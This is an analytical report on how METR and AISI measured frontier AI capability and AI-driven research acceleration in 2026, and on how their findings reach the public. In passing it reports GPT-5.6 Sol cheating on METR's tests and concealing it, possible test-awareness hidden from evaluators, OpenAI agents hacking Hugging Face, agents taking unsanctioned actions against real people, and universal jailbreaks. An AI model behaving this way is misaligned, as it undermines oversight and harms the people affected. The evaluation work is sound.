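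Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made contributions entirely by itself. METR had criticized Anthropic's February argument for not accounting for this kind of partial acceleration. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in this finding.

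Using these results to check test scores against reality is somewhat circular, because although the acceleration happened in a company doing real research, METR measured it with benchmarks. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers software can check, so if Anthropic's models improved less at messy work, the index would overstate their progress. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged this, and also that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

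Readers can do little to resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

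### Anthropic's figures beside METR's

The company's published and internal figures look contradictory until one sees that they measure different things.

| Evidence from 2026 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 130 staff, March | Each person's own output with Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
| Safety document for Mythos Preview, April | AI's effect on the overall pace of progress | "Well short of" a doubling |
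| Code records, second quarter | Code per developer | 8 times |
| Public Risk Report, August | AI's effect on the pace of research | Less than 2 times |
| Safety document for Haiku 5.5 | Growth of the capability index | 1.7 times |
| Informal staff polls, October | Each person's own productivity with the newest internal model | About 12 times |
| METR's assessment, October | Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |

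The polls are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the rest. The Indian Express reports that a few months earlier, when staff were using Mythos 5, they had estimated their gain at about half as much. If a company's pace grows with its researchers' output to the power 0.55, its researchers must be about 3.2 times as productive for it to move 1.9 times as fast, and researchers twelve times as productive would nearly quadruple its pace. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. The 2025 trial suggests that people may also overestimate the help they get.

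The figures from August matter more, because Kwa describes a doubling as Anthropic's threshold. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

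With an uncertainty that runs from 1.3 to 3, no available method can tell 1.97 from 2.03. A company that reports only which side of the line its best estimate falls on makes the result sound far more settled than it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) handles this better by giving two answers. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These answers are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come well before the danger, and twice the pace is still far from METR's tenfold bar. McCandlish said that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

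## Measuring newer models

METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a measurement of one of them goes out of date in about half the time, so evaluators have to keep measuring. Testing a new model can show whether it is on trend or nearing a threshold, whether an earlier finding of low risk still holds, and whether the test still works.

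A score alone may not show whether an earlier risk finding still applies to a newer model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored on trend in November 2025, but METR also relied on another conclusion in deciding that its low-risk finding for GPT-5 still held: that OpenAI had not changed the model's access, architecture or training incentives in ways that mattered to the risk. A model can score the same as the previous one and still be more dangerous if its developer gives it more access or rewards it for hiding its reasoning.

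If the test no longer works, the other answers aren't worth much. During 2026 this became METR's main difficulty.

### Which models METR measures

METR doesn't measure every notable release. It says its capacity is limited and that it tends to prioritise measurements that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. It sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, which can take months. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR published the model's time horizon in February 2026.

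Companies release models faster than an evaluator can measure them one at a time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November. A time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so evaluating all eight in turn would take at least two to four months.

In May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. The missing estimates are not evidence that these models were weak. GPT-5.5 had outscored every virologist on SecureBio's test and completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Strong models may be more likely to lack an estimate, because an estimate is hardest to defend when a model can complete nearly every task in the suite.

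METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If METR skipped the strongest model of a given period, a trend line drawn through the results would be too low at that point.

### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, METR's suite had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, increasing the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or its scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

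Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the new suite, compared with six of 14 in the old one, so the top of the scale now depended more on guesses about how long the tasks take people.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI developed. To check whether this affected scores, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the new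 tasks and from chance, and only a small part from the new software.

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes are within the error bars, but together they made the trend steeper, because estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newest rose. The doubling time shortened by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks produce a slightly different trend because they have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

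In March, METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The mistake affected strong models most because they pass most of the suite. Their fitted curves reach 50% beyond most of the data, so a curve that is too flat overestimates the horizon.

### Which comparisons are valid

A comparison between two models is most reliable when both have attempted the same tasks and METR has analysed the results in the same way. Taking GPT-5's time horizon from the old suite and Opus 4.5's from the new one would suggest that Opus 4.5 can do tasks 2.3 times as long. The ratio is 2.1 when both horizons come from the old suite and 1.5 when both come from the new one, so even a valid comparison depends a good deal on which tasks METR uses.

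The change of suite affects how fast OpenAI's models appear to have improved between November 2025 and June 2026. Comparing the original 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a doubling about every three and a half months. But METR later measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the new suite too, and got just under four hours. That starting figure gives a doubling time of nearly five months, or about four months if the March correction lowered the figure by the full 20%. These estimates are rough because cheating undermined the GPT-5.6 Sol result.

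To join two versions of a test properly, evaluators need to run old models on the new version. METR did this for only 14 of its 33 models. Some models were no longer available, and others would have needed a substantially different scaffold or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023, so its long-run trend combines old-suite results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new-suite results for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This is reassuring about the overall trend since 2019, but it can't show how the earliest models would have done on the new tasks.

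### When the hard tasks ran out

Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model well, METR needs some tasks it can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could say that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy the estimate was. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

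In May, METR gave the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five tasks in the suite were that long.

With only five tasks, an evaluator could rank a weaker model above a much stronger one. A model that can do half of all 16-hour tasks would pass at least four of a random five about 19% of the time, while a model that can do 80% of them would pass three or fewer about 26% of the time.

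METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks it has, which can't show how a model would do on longer tasks that nobody has written. So the interval for Mythos Preview being narrower than the one for Opus 4.6 doesn't mean METR knew more about the stronger model.

Saturation most weakens inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. These arguments need an upper bound on the model's capability, whereas a lower bound is enough to show that a model has passed a threshold. In November 2025, METR argued that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for automated AI research or rogue replication, but it could not later use this suite to show that Mythos Preview was below 20 hours.

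### AISI's cyber trend

Like METR, AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human. For cyberattack tasks, it first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than even the faster trend predicted.

The revision changes forecasts considerably. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A security team that planned for the slower growth would, after a year, face models able to carry out attacks about twice as long as it had expected.

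Two results above the line could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump that later models don't repeat. AISI's suite is too close to saturation to show how far above the line those results are. Still, METR and AISI both found shorter doubling times with largely different tasks, so a fault in one organisation's suite is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. Both use tidy tasks that software can score, so their results don't show whether progress on messier work has sped up as much.

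### Horizons that nobody measured

When METR has no result for a model, others estimate one. Epoch's Capabilities Index rises roughly in step with time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a common rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can do 30- to 40-hour tasks.

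Naam thinks such estimates are badly misleading about real work. His reading of the companies' own data is that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The index implies horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

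Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for that, the index-based estimates are three to four times too long. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against reading an extrapolated horizon as the length of job a model can do inside an AI company. It is weaker evidence about whether the models would reach those horizons on METR's own tasks.

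Another weakness of the extrapolation is that the rule of thumb comes from models METR could measure, and METR can't use its suite to confirm whether the rule holds above 16 hours. Suppose a new model scores ten points higher on the index than the last one METR measured. At the rule's five points per doubling, its horizon would be four times as long. If the true figure is four points, the horizon would be 5.7 times as long, and if it is six, 3.2 times.

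### Longer tasks and their cost

The obvious remedy for saturation is longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its testers, one attempt at an 80-hour task would cost $4,000 to $8,000. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded, so if failures took as long as successes, three successful timings might take six attempts and cost $24,000 to $48,000. A suite of 30 such tasks would cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million in testers' pay alone.

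MirrorCode, the benchmark that METR shares with Epoch, reduces the cost of scoring. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language, without access to the source code. Evaluators can then check the copy by comparing its behaviour with the original's. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR says that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

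This raised the upper limit from hours to weeks, but for an unusually convenient kind of work, in which the goal is exact and the agent never has to decide what is worth building. METR found that models were also strong at other work where progress is easy to check, such as finding security flaws and making programs run faster. A high score on MirrorCode is therefore good evidence that a model can sustain long engineering work, but poor evidence that it can direct research.

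METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

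METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% increase in speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

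These results are a useful check on long time horizons, because agents that complete week-long programming projects were still poor value for making code that experts had already refined slightly faster. But the results come from one contest, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so the cost of a success is hard to estimate.

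### Tasks that people have to judge

Neither MirrorCode nor the speedrun tests much of the judgement that research requires. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR set agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. Rogue replication would require similar abilities, so the result was more relevant to that threat than another programming score would have been.

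Challenges like these are hard to repeat on every new model because somebody qualified has to judge the quality of the work, and two judges may disagree. Eight challenges are also too few to give a precise average or a doubling time. They can show what a model is bad at, but an evaluator would struggle to tell from them whether the next model is on trend.

METR updated its capability measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks than the earlier suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving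 exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

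Designing an evaluation is part of AI research, so the complete failure is evidence about whether AI can fully automate that research. It is less reassuring about acceleration, because an assistant without good research taste can still help someone who has it. METR had already found AI speeding up research at Anthropic while people supplied most of the judgement.

### Claude Opus 5.5

METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of a follow-up when the old suite is no longer adequate. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Evaluators can use such ratings to test some judgement without assembling a new panel for each model.

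METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The second question is more about the company than the model, and tests of the finished model can't answer it by themselves.

Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5.5 was moderately better than Claude Fable 5.1, without a sudden jump, and that on long tasks it showed weaknesses a human specialist would probably avoid. The article also reports that METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

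Those findings answer two of the four questions fairly well. Opus 5.5 was a moderate step up from Fable 5.1, and METR's view that full automation was out of reach still held. METR did not address the threshold question, saying it had not set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 made a threshold judgement, concluding that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination".

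That may be true, but consistency is weak support for it, because ten days of testing a model could easily produce the same findings whether AI had made the company 1.5 or 2.5 times as fast. METR's longer assessment inside Anthropic, which ended the following month, estimated the overall acceleration at about a factor of two. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

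### Assessing a company instead of a model

The question about Anthropic's pace is one reason to stop treating each release as the natural time for an evaluation. A model may spend weeks writing code on its developer's own systems before it is released. METR (2025) says that its assessment of GPT-5, which also considered models that might soon follow, inspired it to extend risk assessment across the industry.

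The *Frontier Risk Report* was its first attempt. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. For its findings on capability, METR drew on the eight challenges, six benchmarks (four of them its own) and public evidence of how AI performs in real work. It also considered what expected evidence was missing. For example, if agents could already run long projects alone, one would expect to see some of the results.

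These sources let METR check benchmark scores against the work agents were doing inside the companies, which already included significant engineering. METR could also state its conclusion without the caveats its earlier assessments had needed. At least for risks from misaligned AI, METR considers assessing a company periodically much more promising than assessing a single model when it is released.

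A fixed schedule also deals with the problem of missing models, since it covers a company's strongest system whether or not the public can use it. But the evaluations take time, and companies have to agree to let evaluators in. METR published its report on 19 May, seven weeks after the end of the period it covered. In it, METR warned that harder-to-stop rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

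METR lists two exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026. About four and a half months passed between them, long enough for time horizons to double if they grow at recently estimated rates. The exercises are hard to compare because the first covered rogue deployments in four companies and the second covered the pace of research in one. To show whether the risk of a rogue deployment is rising, METR would have to ask the same companies the same questions again.

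## Reporting findings to policymakers and the public

Whether evaluators assess one model or a whole company, they depend on the developer for access, and the developer usually sets conditions on what they can publish. Readers need to know those conditions to judge what a published finding might leave out.

### What an evaluator is free to publish

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's summary before publication.

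METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's reviewers would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review and could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

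The legal right matters even if OpenAI never used it, because readers see only the evaluations that are published. If companies blocked one worrying conclusion in every ten, the public would have too optimistic a view even if the other nine were accurate. METR's statement rules this out for GPT-5.6 Sol, if readers trust METR, but it can't cover unpublished evaluations.

METR supported the arrangement anyway. It thinks companies should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and it wanted to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had described its pre-release tests as informal pilots. It said that outside evaluators ought to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and that it had neither yet.

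An evaluator can partly make up for these limits by describing what the company removed. METR's GPT-5 report left out details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed these cuts in a forum comment and said none affected the conclusions. A year later, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to find out why. They began METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by stating that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

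Anthropic has since offered broader terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

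Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with different publication rights.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the summary and could block some conclusions |
| Anthropic's first tier, which includes SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve publication |
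| Anthropic's second tier | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier, which METR uses | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | As in the second tier |

In the upper two tiers, Anthropic cannot veto a finding, its redactions must be narrowly defined, and evaluators can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. But a company can still remove the evidence for a finding it can't veto, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment of the company's pace. METR started that work in August, before Anthropic announced these terms, so it only partly shows how the company will use them.

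Companies have reasons to be cautious about sharing information. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Information shared with an evaluator can also leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to an unreleased model by a codename. METR's *Updates* page summarises two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

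AISI keeps parts of its methods confidential and publishes selected results. Secrecy protects the measurements, because developers can't easily train a model for a test they haven't seen, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. AISI has published a good deal about some tests, including the design of its 32-step cyber range and the mistakes in its July incident. In other cases the public gets only a summary. For example, the government's announcement of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that the strength of safeguards varied between companies but did not name them.

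### STREAM and AEF-1

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) mentions two reporting standards that METR staff contributed to. STREAM sets out what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous. As of late 2025, it focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency in evaluations by outside organisations.

SecureBio's virology test shows why readers need the kind of disclosure that STREAM is meant to ensure. A company could truthfully announce that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists. Readers would interpret the claim differently if they also knew that each virologist worked alone, that the model still got more than half the questions wrong, and that nobody had to carry out the advice in a laboratory.

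METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR lists AISI among its funders, so readers should not treat the two organisations as fully independent when their findings agree.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is a harder case because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet these criteria, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded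 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which seems the safer rule.

Judged under AEF-1's three headings, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was financially independent and had fairly good access to the model, but its weakness was OpenAI's control over publication. Readers can take that control into account mainly because METR disclosed it.

### Findings for governments

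AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 as its first public overview of two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report is meant to inform policy, guide work with AI developers and help the country stay ahead of fast-changing risks. AISI's findings also inform its regular contact with companies, national security agencies and other governments.

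According to the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report does not make policy recommendations, predict the future or assess the real-world risks of current AI. People who disagree about regulation can therefore use the same data, but ministers have to work out for themselves how test results relate to risk.

Some headlines in the press release are easier to defend than others. The government said that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier, so readers can see what changed and by how much. It also said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that used to be beyond them, but didn't say how people without AI had done. An official who read only that headline would probably have expected AI to give novices a large advantage,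 but the trial that Hong and colleagues later published found no detectable advantage on its main measure.

The government was more careful in reporting on safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The press release included both this roughly 40-fold improvement and the fact that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

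Other findings went out of date quickly. According to the release, the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, an estimate AISI later shortened to 4.7 months. The release also said that no model had behaved harmfully or spontaneously in AISI's tests. Seven months later, agents in one of those tests took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The government's plan to publish the report regularly should help, but officials who keep a copy will still need to check its date before quoting it.

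METR has given governments advice as well as findings. In March 2025 it submitted its *Response to Request for Information* to the US government, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. The response recommended better security at AI companies, formal standards for how and when developers should measure dangerous capabilities, and preparations for outside oversight of the largest projects. METR also wanted the government to measure how far the leading companies had automated their own research. It argued that slow tests delay harmless systems, but that a developer that learns late of a dangerous ability may have left it unprotected for months.

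The submission included an early version of the time-horizon result. METR wrote that the horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over 30 minutes, and that on this trend AI systems would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within another five. The arithmetic is correct. Going from 30 minutes to a 167-hour working month takes about 8.4 doublings, or just under five years at seven months each. But METR did not mention in this passage that the horizon is for a 50% success rate, or that the tasks come mainly from software. An official could easily have concluded that AI would soon do any month-long job reliably. Evaluators' own summaries, as well as press coverage, can therefore mislead policymakers.

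METR quoted the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of AI capabilities and risks, to argue that AI was already speeding up its own development. The report noted that the effect on the pace of progress had "received little study". An international review can help policymakers by identifying gaps like this as well as by collecting findings. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was one attempt to fill this gap.

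METR also advises the European AI Office on assessing loss of control, under a technical assistance contract that provides a small part of METR's income. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents across the industry.

### Whether a measurement has changed a decision

It is hard to find a documented case in which an outside evaluator's measurement changed what a government or company did. The UK government says that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies decide how to release models, but its factsheet gives no example of a decision they changed.

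Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos because of its cyber abilities comes closest. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, describes it as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. A capability finding clearly came before the decision, but she does not credit any outside measurement. Anthropic had its own test results and might have made the same decision without anyone else's.

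Much of evaluators' influence may go unreported, because an evaluator can warn a company privately and the company can fix the problem before release without either mentioning it. To document a case, someone would have to publish the result, the decision and what the company had planned to do beforehand. Until companies publish this information, the claim that outside measurements improve decisions is plausible but mostly untested.

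### How people misread the time-horizon graph

METR's graph of time horizons has reached far more people than its risk assessments, mostly through the press, where a short description can easily mislead. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that the length of tasks AI could complete autonomously had doubled about every seven months. That is a fair summary, but it omits whose time METR was measuring. The UK government's press release described AISI's cyber trend in much the same way.

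A reader could take either sentence to mean that AI can now work alone for that long. METR addresses this misreading first in its list of common questions. The hours measure how long the task takes a person, so a model might finish a 16-hour task in three or four hours. A company's announcement that its agent ran for 30 hours without help is weak evidence of the agent's time horizon, because a slow agent can spend 30 hours on a small task.

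METR also rejects the common assumption that a model with an eight-hour horizon can automate every job made up of eight-hour tasks. It gives three reasons. Its times are for people new to a project, its tasks come mainly from software, and most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. As an example from outside software, METR's January list of limitations cites Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even among programming jobs, human effort doesn't always predict a model's success. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming work, and the METR researcher who compiled the list did not know why.

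A model can still fail at tasks well below its time horizon, though readers may easily assume that these are safe to delegate. For example, a model with a 16-hour horizon and the average slope from METR's original suite has a predicted success rate of about 86% on a two-hour task. If a manager gives it 20 such tasks, it will fail about three, and its output may not show which ones.

The model's usefulness depends on how easily people can check its work. Without the model, all 20 tasks would take them 40 hours. If they can check each result in half an hour and catch every failure, they spend about 16 hours, ten on checking and six on redoing the failures. If each check takes two hours, the total rises to about 46 hours, which is longer than doing the tasks without the model. According to the January list, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon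 doesn't double the amount of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be harder to fix.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in the press

METR's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol was hard for journalists to report because METR published three estimates of the model's time horizon and said that none was robust. Two specialist outlets covered it, Transformer in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and The Decoder in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

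| Point | METR | Transformer | The Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of cheating | Highest it had detected in a public model on the same scaffold | Highest of any model METR has tested (subheading) | Higher than any model before it (headline) |
| Time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, with intervals for the first two | 11.3 or over 270 hours, no intervals | 11.3 to over 270 hours, no intervals |
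| Rank | Not significantly beyond the best models | Level with Opus 4.6, behind Mythos | Mythos still leads |
| Fully automated AI research | METR does not expect it | No mention | METR does not expect it |
| OpenAI's right to block conclusions | METR explains it in a note | No mention | No mention |

Both outlets correctly reported the main point, that the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating and that METR trusted none of the figures. Transformer compared the result to a person who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. The comparison conveys the size of the gap well, but it suggests that the barefoot weight is the true one, and METR did not consider even its lowest estimate robust.

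Both outlets reported that the numbers were unreliable, then used the lowest one to rank GPT-5.6 Sol behind Mythos Preview. METR's intervals overlap widely and don't support a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is 5 to 40 hours under the standard method, and Mythos Preview's is 8.5 to 55 hours. Under either of the other scoring rules, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank ahead.

The headlines also omitted METR's careful qualifications, which limited the comparison to cheating that METR had detected, in public models, on one particular scaffold. Without them, a comparison made under one set of conditions becomes a claim about the model's general tendency to cheat.

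The Decoder changed METR's account more subtly, making it tidier and more alarming. It reported that the model cheated in the tests and then tried to hide it. METR did list concealment among the model's tendencies, but it drew on incidents that OpenAI had shared as well as its own observations, and it did not say that the concealment happened in the software tests.

Transformer reported a finding from Apollo Research that METR's summary lacked, which was that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. The model may have detected tests less often, or it may have detected them without mentioning it. A journalist who reads several evaluations together can point out a problem like this, which an evaluator writing about its own tests may miss.

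### One finding for a minister and a newspaper reader

Take METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours with an interval of 8.5 to 55. For a minister, the finding might read:

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on self-contained computing tasks. METR estimates that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled professional, new to the project, at least 16 hours. The 95% interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, and the upper figure is especially uncertain because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. The model is clearly stronger than those of early 2025, but this test cannot show that it is too weak to be dangerous, or how likely a catastrophe is. The tasks did not test whether the model could direct a research programme or hide from people trying to stop it.

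A newspaper reader needs fewer technical terms and a more familiar unit:

> Testers expect Anthropic's new AI model to complete about half of the programming jobs that would take a professional two working days. That two-day figure could really be anywhere from one working day to seven, and the test had too few long jobs for a more exact estimate. The testers used well-defined computing problems with clear answers. They did not test whether the model could do a whole person's job, or whether it could cause a disaster while people were trying to stop it.

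The minister's version states which conclusion the result can't support, because a minister may have to decide whether to demand more testing or stronger precautions. Someone who remembers only "16 hours" could think the model was under a 20-hour limit, although METR's interval extends far beyond 20 hours. The newspaper version leaves out the confidence level and the number of tasks to make room for the failures, which readers are more likely to overlook. Both versions mention the untested abilities in the main text, since a journalist or adviser who shortens them further will probably cut footnotes first.

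### The case for one number, and against it

A single number is easy to remember, and it lets people compare models from different years on one scale. A minister can also understand a day's work more easily than most benchmark scores. METR deliberately kept its method simple. The January list gives ease of understanding as one reason for fitting a plain curve, although a more flexible one would probably describe high success rates better. METR's researchers also care more about the long-run trend than about any single model, and people can follow a trend only if the measure stays the same from year to year.

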